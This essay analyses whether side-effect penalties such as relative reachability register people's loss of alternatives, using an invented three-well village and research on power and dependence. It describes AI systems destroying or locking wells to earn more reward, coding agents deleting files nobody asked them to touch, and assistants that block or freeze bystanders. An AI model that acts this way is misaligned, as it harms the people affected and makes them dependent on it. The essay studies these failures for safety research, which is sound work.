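# Do side-effect penalties on world states register the loss of human alternatives?

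## What are side-effect penalties, and what does it mean to lose an alternative?

Side-effect penalties are deductions from an AI system's reward for changing the world more than its task requires. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers proposed them because designers cannot list in advance everything an AI should leave alone. The best-known penalty, relative reachability, averages how much the AI's actions have reduced its ability to bring about each possible state of the world. The formula does not refer to people, but it might still protect their ability to get what they need without going through the AI.

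### The vase and the omelette

The usual model of an AI that learns from reward is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, each a full description of the modelled world at one moment; a set of actions; a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action; and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. At every step the AI observes the state, picks an action and receives the reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the AI looks for the way of acting with the largest discounted total. The effects of its actions matter to this search only through the rewards they lead to. If the reward function gives points for reaching the far side of a room and has no term for the furniture, smashing a vase on the way does not itself reduce the AI's total.

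A side effect is an impact on the environment that an AI does not need for its objective. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the term this way in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, using the field's stock example of a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked around it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with an omelette, which a robot cook cannot make without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not distinguish side effects from damage the task requires.

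A list of every forbidden disruption would be long, and designers would have to rewrite it for each new setting. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described a general rule of low impact as a minimal form of value alignment, which may be easier to capture than human values in all their complexity. She also doubted that a measure with no human values in it could be useful. Her example, which she credited to Stuart Armstrong, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds unless the water in the bucket was special, and the measure can't distinguish the two cases without information about what people want. The same doubt applies to wells, which matter because people drink from them.

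Coding agents, which are language models with access to a computer's command line, now produce messier side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a script that appends one file to another and works cleanly when run twice. The agent made the script safe to rerun by emptying one of the files, which the user had never asked it to modify. Across the benchmark, frontier agents completed 95.1% of tasks on average, but only 37.0% without the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues selected their 150 tasks from candidates that had already led some agent into harm, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show that a high completion rate can hide a lot of damage. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes by coding agents during evaluation, while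 training with a penalty for such changes comes from older reinforcement learning work.

### Putting a price on impact

One could simply forbid the AI to do anything irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because it would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is a comparison state, such as the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the number of points of task reward subtracted for each unit of deviation.

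A made-up example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for crossing the room through the vase and 49 for going around it, a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.2, and the penalty is applied once. The direct route then scores $50 - 0.2\beta$, so the robot goes around if $\beta$ is above 5. Now suppose an omelette is also worth 50 points and broken eggs also count as 0.2. Cooking scores higher than doing nothing if $\beta$ is below 250, so any value between 5 and 250 gives the behaviour we want in both cases. But if the omelette were worth only half a point, the robot would cook only if $\beta$ were below 2.5, and no single value would work for both.

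The penalty therefore applies to intended effects as well as side effects. The AI will still change the world where the task reward outweighs the penalty. At $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty and the robot walks through the vase, while at a very high $\beta$ it does almost nothing.

Somebody also has to choose $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each small simulated world. They kept the value that scored best on a performance function that represented the designer's true preferences and that the AI never saw. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but no such function is available outside a simulation, so choosing $\beta$ there requires some of the human judgement that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

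The trade-off also appears in language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that grant each other favours, some of which damage an absent team's work. When the experimenters penalised harmful favours, the rate of harm among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer of the favours requested, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The experimenters had told the system which harm to avoid, whereas a general penalty has to work without that information.

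### Dependence

Losing an alternative is easy to underrate because a person may still get the same thing from somebody else. A sociological definition of dependence captures this loss. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) proposes that actor A's dependence on actor B is directly proportional to A's "motivational investment" in goals that B mediates, and inversely proportional to the "availability" of those goals to A outside their relation. For example, a home builder depends more on a loan agency the more he wants the house, and less the more capital other agencies have to offer.

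Although Emerson described the relation in terms of proportions, he committed himself only to the direction of each quantity's effect and left exactly how the two combine to empirical work. He also insisted that the cost of an alternative counts, so a second lender with ruinous terms does little to help the builder.

He then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance on A's part that B could potentially overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence:

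$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

This is power as a potential. B holds it even if B never makes a demand.

Both quantities on the right-hand side concern A. Emerson deliberately left out B's wealth and skill because he took power to be a property of the relation, not of the person who holds it. In one of his examples, two children have only each other to play with until a third moves into the neighbourhood and meets the first but not the second. The first child now depends less on the second and, Emerson predicts, will slowly come to dominate him, although the second child is no worse a playmate than before. If the newcomer then moved away, that alone would restore the second child's standing.

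B can block access to the newcomer instead of waiting for the newcomer to leave. Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, built on Emerson's scheme and listed what people can do when they need a service someone else controls. They can offer something in return, find another supplier, take the service by force or learn to do without. If they can do none of these, they comply. A supplier who wants to keep power must therefore block these options. Blocking the second means "barring access to alternative suppliers", typically through a monopoly. Blau adds that people come to expect a benefit they receive regularly, so withholding it works as a punishment.

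If B is a lender and its last competitor closes, every builder in town needs B more, but B has the same money and can offer the same contracts as before. A measure that counts only these options would show no change. It would show one only if it also counted how builders respond to a worse offer, and that change would appear as a gain for B, so a measure designed to detect losses would still not register it.

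In 1960, Friedrich Hayek described a version of the case involving water. He wrote that the owner of a spring in an oasis could truly coerce settlers who had come there expecting water at a reasonable price and then found that they had no choice but to meet his demands, "perhaps because a second spring dried up" (quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*). Hamowy (1981), in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, objected that without competition nobody can say what price is reasonable, or therefore at what price the contract becomes coercive. He added that an owner who refused to sell at all would leave the settlers even worse off, yet would not be coercing them by Hayek's definition. Emerson's definition avoids this dispute because the settlers' dependence rises when the second spring fails, whatever the owner then charges. It rises whether the spring dried up by itself or the owner filled it with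 sand, so a penalty on the owner's actions would need a baseline that distinguishes the two causes.

Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, raises a serious objection to defining power through relations at all. An infant, for example, depends entirely on a carer who is committed to meeting its needs. Neither can leave, and the infant's goals take priority, so it is unclear which of them holds the power. Pratto would rather ask whether people can fulfil their goals, given their own capacities and what their surroundings make possible. That is the better question for many purposes, but it can miss the loss of alternatives. If a reliable supplier counts as part of the surroundings, people who have lost every other source can still fulfil their goals, and the measure may hardly change. To register that loss, one has to count people's alternatives without the supplier's help, as Emerson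 does by specifying availability *outside* the relation.

### Three wells

In the next example, the supplier is an AI. A village has a near well, a middle well and a far well. The AI can deliver water to each house from its own source outside the village. It can also break or lock a well, and in some versions of the example it can repair one. Villagers can draw from a working well, but they cannot open the AI's locks. If each well is working, locked or broken, the wells alone have $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible states. The village is invented, and the figures about it are illustrative calculations, not results from any paper.

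Blau offers a way to put a number on dependence: the gap between the value of what a supplier provides and the value of the next-best alternative. Say that a day's delivered water is worth 10 to a household. Water from the near, middle and far well is worth 9, 8 and 6, after subtracting the trouble of the walk, and going without is worth 0. If the AI breaks the wells in order of distance, starting with the near one, the household's position changes like this:

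| Wells still working | Value of the best alternative | Dependence on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| near, middle, far | 9 | 1 |
| middle, far | 8 | 2 |
| far | 6 | 4 |
| none | 0 | 10 |

The AI has done the same thing three times, but the household's dependence rises by 1, then 2, then 6, so most of the harm comes with the last well. The order also matters. If the AI starts with the far well, the gap stays at 1, because the household would have gone to the near well anyway. The household has still lost a spare, which Blau's gap does not measure but Emerson's looser term "availability" could include. A lock affects the household exactly as a collapsed shaft does, although the locked well is physically sound.

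Dependence can also grow while all three wells stay open, either because a hot summer makes people want water more or because deliveries improve relative to the wells. No alternative disappears in either case, and there is no obvious reason why a penalty for damage to the world would increase.

The AI might break a well by accident, as with the vase, if the shortest route for a delivery cart runs across a well cover. The reward might also encourage it to break wells. Suppose the AI earns a point per bucket delivered, and the village orders 10 buckets a day while the wells work and 40 once they are gone. Destroying the wells then earns the AI an extra 30 points a day, and the penalty has to exceed that to prevent it. The people measuring the AI's performance would see more deliveries and water in every kitchen.

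A designer who foresaw all this could write a rule about wells. A general penalty is appealing because it might work even if the designer didn't foresee it. Its formula refers to states of the world, including some in which the middle well works. If the AI breaks that well and can no longer bring those states about, a penalty on lost states could rise, even though nobody had told the system about the villagers or their need for water.

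## When does relative reachability register a destroyed alternative?

Relative reachability registers the loss of a well if the AI's model distinguishes a village with the well from one without it, the AI cannot restore the well, and the well would have survived had the AI done nothing. The penalty is then above zero, but it may still be far too small. In the simplest version of the village, destroying the last working well incurs the smallest penalty.

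### From reachability to relative reachability

The penalty builds on a measure of how easily the AI can get from one state to another. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the AI takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma_r$, which is at most 1, makes distant states count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and the maximum selects the policy with the highest average. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. If the best policy gets there in three steps half the time and otherwise never arrives, its reachability is about 0.485.

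Setting $\gamma_r = 1$ removes the discounting, so $R$ becomes the highest probability with which the AI can ever reach $y$. Neither version accounts for the reward the AI would lose in getting there. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a state one step away counts as close even if taking that step would lose the AI a great deal of reward.

Relative reachability takes two states, the current one, $c$, and the baseline, $b$, and compares what the AI can reach from each:

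$$d_{RR}(c; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\ R(b; s) - R(c; s)\big)$$

The sum runs over all $n$ states in the model. For each state $s$, the difference in the brackets is how much harder $s$ is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. If $s$ is easier to reach, the difference is negative and the maximum replaces it with zero, so gains never cancel losses. Dividing by $n$ gives an average between 0 and 1, which $\beta$ converts into points of reward.

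### The ability being measured is the AI's

The sum in relative reachability runs over states of the world, including the condition of every well the model records, but $\pi$ is the AI's policy, so each term measures what the AI could bring about. Krakovna made the same point informally in the AXRP interview, describing relative reachability as comparing the options the agent has after acting with those it would have had if it had done nothing. The common contrast between penalties on changes to the world, such as relative reachability, and penalties on the AI's power, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP), is therefore only partly right. AUP penalises changes in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, treats both penalties as versions of one formula. Relative reachability has one goal for each state and counts only losses,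 while AUP has a list of goals fixed in advance and counts changes in both directions.

People enter the calculation only through the rule that gives the probability of each next state. Krakovna and colleagues mention the actions of other agents alongside the forces of nature as things that can change the environment. In Sushi, one of their test worlds, a hungry customer at the end of a conveyor belt eats any dish that reaches him. The measure does not count his options, because in the model he is part of the environment.

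The same applies to the villagers. For example, the AI can wait for a villager to fetch water from the near well, and so reach a state in which a bucket of it is in someone's kitchen. If the AI breaks the well, waiting no longer works, and the loss registers. But this depends on what the model predicts people will do. If it predicts that nobody will ever walk to the far well, whatever the AI does, then states with far-well water in a kitchen have a reachability of zero both before and after that well collapses. The loss would then register only through a separate record of the well's condition.

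Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later gave a reason for measuring the AI's ability. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), they argue that side effects matter because we may want the AI to do other things in the same environment afterwards. An AI that has broken a vase cannot later put flowers in it. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accepted that breaking the vase would therefore not matter in a throwaway environment, where there are no later tasks.

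This is an odd reason to protect a well, because villagers mind losing one whether or not they would ever have asked the AI to do anything with it. They are most likely to ask the AI to get water into a kitchen, which it can do from its own source even if every well is in ruins. The wells are protected only because the list of possible future tasks also includes reaching every state in which a well works.

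Still, the AI's ability can be a reasonable stand-in for everyone's. If nobody can mend a broken well, the AI and the villagers lose the same thing when it breaks. The AI's ability is also easier to compute because the model already contains its actions. The stand-in fails where the two abilities differ, for example if the AI can reopen a well and the villagers can't.

### When the penalty is above zero

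Without discounting, the penalty is positive exactly when the AI cannot be certain of getting back from the current state to the baseline state. If it can be certain of getting back, it can go back and then reach anything it could have reached from there, so no state has become harder to reach and the penalty is zero. If it cannot, the penalty is positive because the baseline state is itself one of the states in the sum, and its reachability is 1 from itself but less than 1 from the current state.

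The three conditions for a well follow from this. If the model records only whether kitchens have water, and the AI's deliveries fill the gap, the village with the well and the village without it are the same state, so the penalty is zero. If the model distinguishes them but the AI could rebuild the well, the state with the well is still reachable and the penalty is again zero. If the well would have collapsed in that same hour anyway, the baseline also contains a collapsed well, so the AI loses no reachability relative to it.

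With discounting, any difference from the baseline registers at least slightly, because getting back takes time. Without discounting, relative reachability is zero in the same cases as unreachability, a much simpler measure that depends only on whether the AI can return to the baseline state. Counting all the other states affects the size of the penalty.

### The price of each well

This illustrative calculation omits the village's locks. Each of the three wells either works or is broken, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ states. The AI can break wells, and nobody can repair them. There is no discounting, and the baseline at each step is the state the village would be in if the AI had skipped only that step's action.

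While all the wells work, the AI can reach all 8 states, since it can break any combination of wells. Once it has broken the near well, it can no longer reach the 4 states in which that well works. All 4 were reachable from the baseline, so each adds 1 to the sum, and the penalty is $4/8 = 1/2$. The same calculation gives the penalties for the next two wells. The last column gives the rise in a household's dependence, calculated from the values used earlier (10 for delivered water, and 9, 8 and 6 for the wells).

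| Well broken | States still reachable | Penalty | Rise in dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| middle | 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| far | 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 6 |

The penalty falls as the harm grows. Each breakage halves the number of states the AI can still reach, so each one removes fewer states than the last. If the AI starts with the far well instead, the penalties are the same but dependence rises by 0, 0 and 9, so the household's entire loss comes at the last step, which has the smallest penalty. More wells make this worse. In a village with ten, the penalty is 1/2 for breaking the first well and 1/1,024 for breaking the last.

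Krakovna and colleagues work through a similar but smaller case, with two vases and an AI whose goal is to do nothing. The penalty for breaking one vase is 1/2 without discounting and $(1+\gamma_r)/4$ with it. If breaking a well takes one step, the same method gives discounted penalties of $(1+\gamma_r)^2/8$ for the first well, $(1+\gamma_r)/8$ for the second and $1/8$ for the third. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ these are 0.495, 0.249 and 0.125. Heavier discounting brings the penalties closer together, but no value of $\gamma_r$ makes the penalty for the last well larger than the penalty for the first.

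The calculation doesn't depend on the objects being wells. Destroying three ornaments on the village green, equally breakable and equally beyond repair, would also bring penalties of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the model includes both wells and ornaments, and the ornaments are already gone, the penalties for the wells are only 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. This holds whether the AI or a storm smashed the ornaments, because in either case the states with intact ornaments can't be reached from the new baseline either. Adding other details, such as which lamps are lit, doesn't change the fractions as long as the AI can still switch the lamps on and off.

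The shrinking penalty matters most when the AI gains something by destroying the wells. In the earlier example, it gained an extra 30 points a day, or 900 over thirty days if we ignore the discounting of rewards. Suppose $\beta$ is 2,000. With three wells standing, the penalty for breaking them all is $2{,}000 \times 7/8 = 1{,}750$ points, which exceeds the gain, so the AI leaves them alone. If a storm has already destroyed one, the penalty for breaking the other two is 750. If only one is left, the penalty for breaking it is 250. Both are below 900, so the AI destroys the remaining wells in the two villages that are closer to having none. Protecting a single remaining well would take a $\beta$ above 7,200. The penalty for breaking the first ornament in an undamaged village would then be at least 3,600 points.

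The measure can also register a loss that people would hardly notice. Krakovna and colleagues compare a room in which vase 1 is broken with a baseline in which vase 2 is broken instead. Each room has one good vase, but the penalty is 1/4, because the AI can no longer reach the state in which only vase 1 is intact. Likewise, an AI that broke the near well and dug an equally good one beside it would still be penalised for breaking the first. Krakovna and colleagues chose this deliberately. They considered penalising a fall in empowerment, which is roughly how much information an actor's actions carry about the states that follow, but objected that an AI could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, destroy the vase, and keep the same empowerment throughout. Counting each state separately avoids this problem, but it means the AI gets no credit for providing a perfect substitute.

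### The Box experiment

The experimental evidence that relative reachability responds to the size of a loss comes mainly from Box, a gridworld (a small simulated world made of squares). The AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each move, and a box blocks its way. On the shortest route, the AI pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the AI pushes the box to the right and can later push it back.

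Neither route lets the AI restore the starting state exactly, because after pushing the box back it is standing on the wrong side of it. The unreachability measure therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty of 1, and the AI has no reason to take the longer one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the AI can no longer reach any state where the box is somewhere else.

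Krakovna and colleagues trained the AI with tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the safe route and 0 meant the box in the corner. With no penalty, the AI scored 0. With every baseline they used, it also scored 0 under the unreachability penalty but close to 1 under relative reachability. Since they tuned $\beta$ on this score, the experiment shows only that a suitable $\beta$ exists in Box.

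The Box result is good evidence only that relative reachability favours losing few states over losing many. That same preference gives a small penalty for breaking the last well in the village, since doing so loses few states. The relative reachability paper criticises unreachability for penalising breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does penalise breaking a hundred more, but if all the vases are alike and beyond repair, the first adds 1/2 to the penalty and the other ninety-nine together add slightly less than 1/2.

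The Box result is also a toy result from 2018 and 2019, and the relative reachability paper calls its environments simplistic. Calculating the penalty exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which the paper says is not feasible in anything more complex than a gridworld.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested a successor that rewards the AI for keeping future tasks achievable. In worlds without chance events, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. When they ran it on Box again, the AI caused no side effects with the exact method, but 0.22 per episode when a small neural network estimated the values. In a larger puzzle with two boxes, it again caused none with the exact method and 0.53 per episode with the network. In the hardest case, with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. With the network, the AI caused 1.04 side effects per episode,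 about a third of the 3 caused by an AI with no such reward.

It also relied on sampling, with ten possible future tasks drawn for each estimate. Sampling could miss the loss of the last well in particular. In a village with ten wells, breaking the last one loses a single state out of 1,024, and ten states drawn at random would include that one about 1% of the time. The average of many estimates would be correct, but most individual estimates would show no loss.

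Researchers still test such penalties in gridworlds. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) placed vats between the AI and its destination and used a related penalty, computed from randomly generated goals. In the basic setting, the share of vats left intact was 0.038 without the penalty and 0.995 with it.

They then put a trapped person inside a vat. Without a penalty, the AI freed the person 98.7% of the time, because smashing the vat was the quickest way through. With the penalty alone, it freed the person 0.3% of the time, because the penalty protected the vat, as designed, and did not include the person's needs. Adding a separate reward for the person's welfare brought the rescue rate back to 99.8%. None of these experiments includes a person who can choose between suppliers, so none tests directly whether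 the penalty would register the loss of an alternative.

### What weights on states would have to know

With equal weights, every state counts as equally worth keeping. Suppose we add a third condition to each well, "reinforced", meaning nothing can ever break it. Reinforcing a well rules out the states in which it is broken, just as breaking it rules out those in which it is reinforced. Each action puts two thirds of the states out of reach, so the AI receives the same penalty for either.

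Krakovna and colleagues suggest multiplying each state's term in the sum by a weight $w_s$, since we care about some states more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. Their 2020 paper similarly leaves learning which future tasks matter to later work. Weights would help with some of the problems above. A low weight on states with broken wells would make the penalty for reinforcing a well about half the penalty for breaking it. But if the weights depended only on the wells, states in which a given ornament is intact would still have half of the total weight, and the penalty for breaking the first ornament would still be 1/2. To make that penalty small, the designer would have to give a low weight to every state with an intact ornament, even though nobody minds the ornaments being there.

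Wells that can replace one another are harder to handle. In the earlier village with 8 states, the villagers might rate each state by the value of a household's best working well. For example, the state with only the far well working gets 6, and the state with all three working gets 9. If these ratings serve as the weights, breaking the near, middle and far wells in turn incurs penalties of 36, 16 and 6. Breaking the last well still gets the smallest penalty, even though the ratings are accurate.

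Different ratings would not fix this as long as no weight is negative. When the AI breaks the far well last, it loses access to one state, the one in which only the far well works. When it breaks the far well first, it loses access to that state and three others. So the penalty for breaking a given well can never rise as the others disappear, even though the loss to a household whose wells can replace one another does rise. If the weights also treat the three wells alike, the penalty can at best stay constant. Putting a third of the total weight on each state with exactly one working well makes the penalty 1/3 for every breakage. This leaves a weight of zero for the state with all three wells working, which few villagers would propose.

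A flat penalty may be good enough. A designer could set $\beta$ high enough to protect the last well. The AI would then be just as careful with spare wells, which is overcautious but not dangerous.

Matching the household's loss exactly takes negative weights:

| Wells working in the state | Villagers' rating | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| far | 6 | 6 |
| middle | 8 | 8 |
| near | 9 | 9 |
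| middle, far | 8 | −6 |
| near, far | 9 | −6 |
| near, middle | 9 | −8 |
| near, middle, far | 9 | 6 |

With the weights in the last column, breaking the near well first puts the four states that contain it out of reach, for a penalty of $9 - 6 - 8 + 6 = 1$, which equals the rise in dependence. Breaking the middle well next adds $8 - 6 = 2$, and breaking the far well adds 6. The penalties also match the rise in dependence if the wells are broken in any other order. But the weights no longer measure how good a state is. The negative weights correct for double counting, because a household with two working wells does not get the value of both. They would also reward the AI for any action whose only effect was to put a village with two working wells out of reach. To learn such weights, a system would have to find out how much each well is worth when the others are missing, which people may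 never have had to think about.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe a similar difficulty in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. They conclude that such penalties need some notion of which effects are bad, and that specifying this is an open problem, because a designer can get it wrong as easily as the original reward.

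Krakovna granted much of this in the AXRP interview. She said that if an impact measure needs human preferences anyway, building one is not necessarily easier than learning human values in general. She thought a reward with a separate low-impact part might still be easier to interpret. The table above partly supports this, since anyone checking the weights would at least notice the −8.

Another method in the 2019 paper may handle substitutes better than weights do. For worlds with very many states, Krakovna and colleagues propose giving the AI credit for reaching a state similar to the target, as defined by a distance measure. They meant this as a practical approximation, but it could also represent the fact that one well can substitute for another. Suppose the measure treats all states with at least one working well as identical, and as infinitely far from the state with none. Breaking the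 first two wells then incurs no penalty, because the AI can still reach a state equivalent to any it has lost. Breaking the third, which leaves the household with no working well, incurs a penalty of 7/8. Someone still has to specify which wells are similar enough to count as the same.

Both remedies operate on the AI's ability to bring states about. A weight multiplies any fall in that ability, so even a very large weight on states with working wells gives a penalty of zero if the ability has not fallen.

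## What if the AI could restore the alternative but people could not?

Undiscounted relative reachability assigns no penalty for the loss of a well that the AI could restore, even if the AI never restores it and no one else can. The AI's ability to restore the well later therefore fully offsets people's present loss in the penalty calculation.

The undiscounted penalty is meant to ignore changes the AI can reverse. In Vase, another test world from the relative reachability paper, the AI earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Removing the vase adds no penalty, because the AI could put it back. Krakovna and colleagues count an undiscounted version of relative reachability among the penalties that did best across their test worlds. This design becomes a problem when people need the missing alternative in the meantime and cannot restore it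 themselves.

### One well, lost in three ways

If a village has only the near well, the model has two states: the well is usable or it isn't. As before, delivered water is worth an illustrative 10 to a household, and water from this well is worth 9. The baseline is the village with a usable well.

Suppose the AI breaks the well and could repair it in ten steps. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachability of the usable state falls from 1 to $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. The other state becomes easier to reach, but the penalty ignores increases in reachability, so it is $0.096/2$, or about 0.048. If the AI instead locks the well and could open it in one step, the reachability of the usable state falls only to 0.99, and the penalty is 0.005.

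| What happens to the well | Penalty, undiscounted | Penalty at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | Rise in dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken beyond repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| broken, and the AI could repair it in ten steps | 0 | 0.048 | 9 |
| locked, and the AI holds the key | 0 | 0.005 | 9 |

The household is in the same position in all three rows. In the last two rows, villagers can drink from the well only if the AI chooses to let them, yet the penalty for the lock is a hundredth of the penalty for destroying the well.

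Discounting doesn't help much, because it counts the steps the AI would need if it started now. If the AI is certain of being able to return to the baseline state in $k$ steps, no state is more than $k$ steps further away than it was, so

$$d_{RR}(c; b) \le 1 - \gamma_r^{\,k}$$

however much people have lost. Nor does the length of the loss count if each action is compared with skipping that action alone. The AI incurs 0.005 on the day it turns the key and nothing afterwards, since on every later day doing nothing would also leave the well locked. Ten years behind a lock cost as much as an hour. Opening the well brings a second penalty of 0.005, because the locked state is then one step further away. An AI with no other reason to open it scores higher by leaving it shut.

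In the village with three wells and $\beta$ at 2,000, the penalty for breaking all the wells exceeded the 900 points the AI would gain over thirty days. If the AI can instead lock or open any well in one step, each lock puts half of the 8 states one step further away, for a penalty of $(1-\gamma_r)(1+\gamma_r)^2/8$, or 0.00495, before multiplying by $\beta$. The total penalty for locking all three is 29.7 points, slightly less than the 30 extra points the AI earns on the first day. The penalty therefore stops the AI from breaking the wells but not from locking them, which brings in the same money.

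Raising $\beta$ enough to deter the AI from locking the three wells would also leave it doing very little for the village. $\beta$ would have to exceed about 60,600 for the penalty to outweigh the gain from locking the wells over the thirty days. At that value, if the model also records a lamp that the AI can switch on or off in one step, switching it would incur a penalty of about 300 points, exactly as much as locking a well.

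The table also shows that the penalty falls as the AI becomes more capable. It gives an AI that cannot mend wells a strong reason not to break one, but gives almost none to an AI that can mend them quickly. Without discounting, an AI that could rebuild anything could take anything away from people and incur no penalty, as long as it could still give it back.

Locking the well could cause damage that unlocking it would not undo, such as an orchard dying or a family moving away for good. If the model includes orchards and families, the penalty would rise because the AI could no longer reach states where the orchard is alive or the family lives in the village. But in this village the AI brings water to every house, which prevents the lasting damage that the penalty would have registered.

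### Who holds the key

The penalty can be higher for giving up control than for locking the well. Suppose the model includes who holds the key and has three states: the well is open and the AI has the key, the well is locked and the AI has the key, or the well is open and the villagers have the key for good. While the AI has the key, it can reach all three states. Once it hands the key over, it can reach only the third, so the undiscounted penalty for handing it over is 2/3. The penalty for locking the well is zero.

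Here relative reachability discourages the one action that would free the villagers from depending on the AI's goodwill, because the penalty counts the control the AI gives up but not the control the villagers gain.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test world in which two workers each need to make a box in a factory with only one key. The first worker is an AI that learns how to act, and the second follows a fixed routine. If the AI leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second worker scores −123. If it returns the key on its way out, the scores are −25 and −33.

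Returning the key lowers the AI's reward by one point and raises the other worker's by 90. When Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added the other worker's reward, multiplied by a weight, to the AI's own, the AI returned the key at any weight above 1/90. With a weight of zero it kept the key, because returning it would only have lowered its own reward.

They also describe a worker who carries a tool for a whole shift after finishing with it. Undiscounted relative reachability would not penalize this as long as the worker could still put the tool back, even if everyone else had spent the day waiting. The example is artificial, since the second worker only waits when the key is missing, whereas real people might make a copy. But villagers who can't open the AI's locks are in much the same position as the second worker.

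### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI can also cut people off while helping someone else. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studies an assistant that serves one person, the user, while a second person, the bystander, pursues their own goals. All three move through small gridworlds with walls and boxes. Both people are simulated and take the shortest path to their goals. They can stand on the same goal square, so both can succeed. Only the assistant can move the boxes, so if a box blocks a corridor, neither person can clear it.

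The assistant doesn't know what either person wants. Its reward is an estimate of the user's empowerment, or one of three simpler measures of how much choice the user has. To estimate a person's empowerment, Yang and colleagues simulate many short runs that begin with each of that person's possible moves and continue with everyone moving at random. They then calculate

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_a \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x} P_a(x) \log \frac{P_a(x)}{P(x)}$$

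where $|A|$ is the number of possible moves, $P_a(x)$ is the share of runs beginning with move $a$ that end with the person on square $x$, and $P(x)$ is the average of these shares over all moves. If someone is walled in and ends up on the same square whatever they try, the two shares are equal and their empowerment is zero.

By their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over time than with a reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random. They also prove a sufficient condition for this, based on trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. If the trained assistant takes such actions more than the reference assistant does, by a total of $\eta$, and everything else it does differently gives the bystander back at most $\epsilon$, then it disempowers the bystander whenever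 $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$. The proof does little more than add up these losses and gains, since it assumes that the assistant often takes the harmful actions. The experiments have to show whether a trained assistant does so.

In the first of four hand-built grids, the assistant disempowered the bystander. It freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the hallway the bystander needed. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back later, but it never did. In other grids, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant with no body, which could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander. When it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, it did so more and more often as training went on.

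Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals around in the hallway grid to make 110 variants, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. For the revised paper, they generated 100 layouts of 5 by 5 squares for each of four sets of abilities. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the set of abilities. Assistants blocked bystanders, froze them or left them trapped. Leaving someone trapped can count as disempowerment here because an assistant acting at random would sometimes free them.

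These rates don't measure how often the same thing would happen in a house or a hospital. The program that generated the layouts put the user in a spot with few exits and placed boxes next to it, so helping the user meant moving boxes in a cramped space. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck. The well is also a bottleneck, as is any service with few suppliers.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 variants where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. This was better than they had expected. But the user earned significantly less than with the original assistant, while the bystander earned more. Whether that is a good trade depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve,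 which they leave open.

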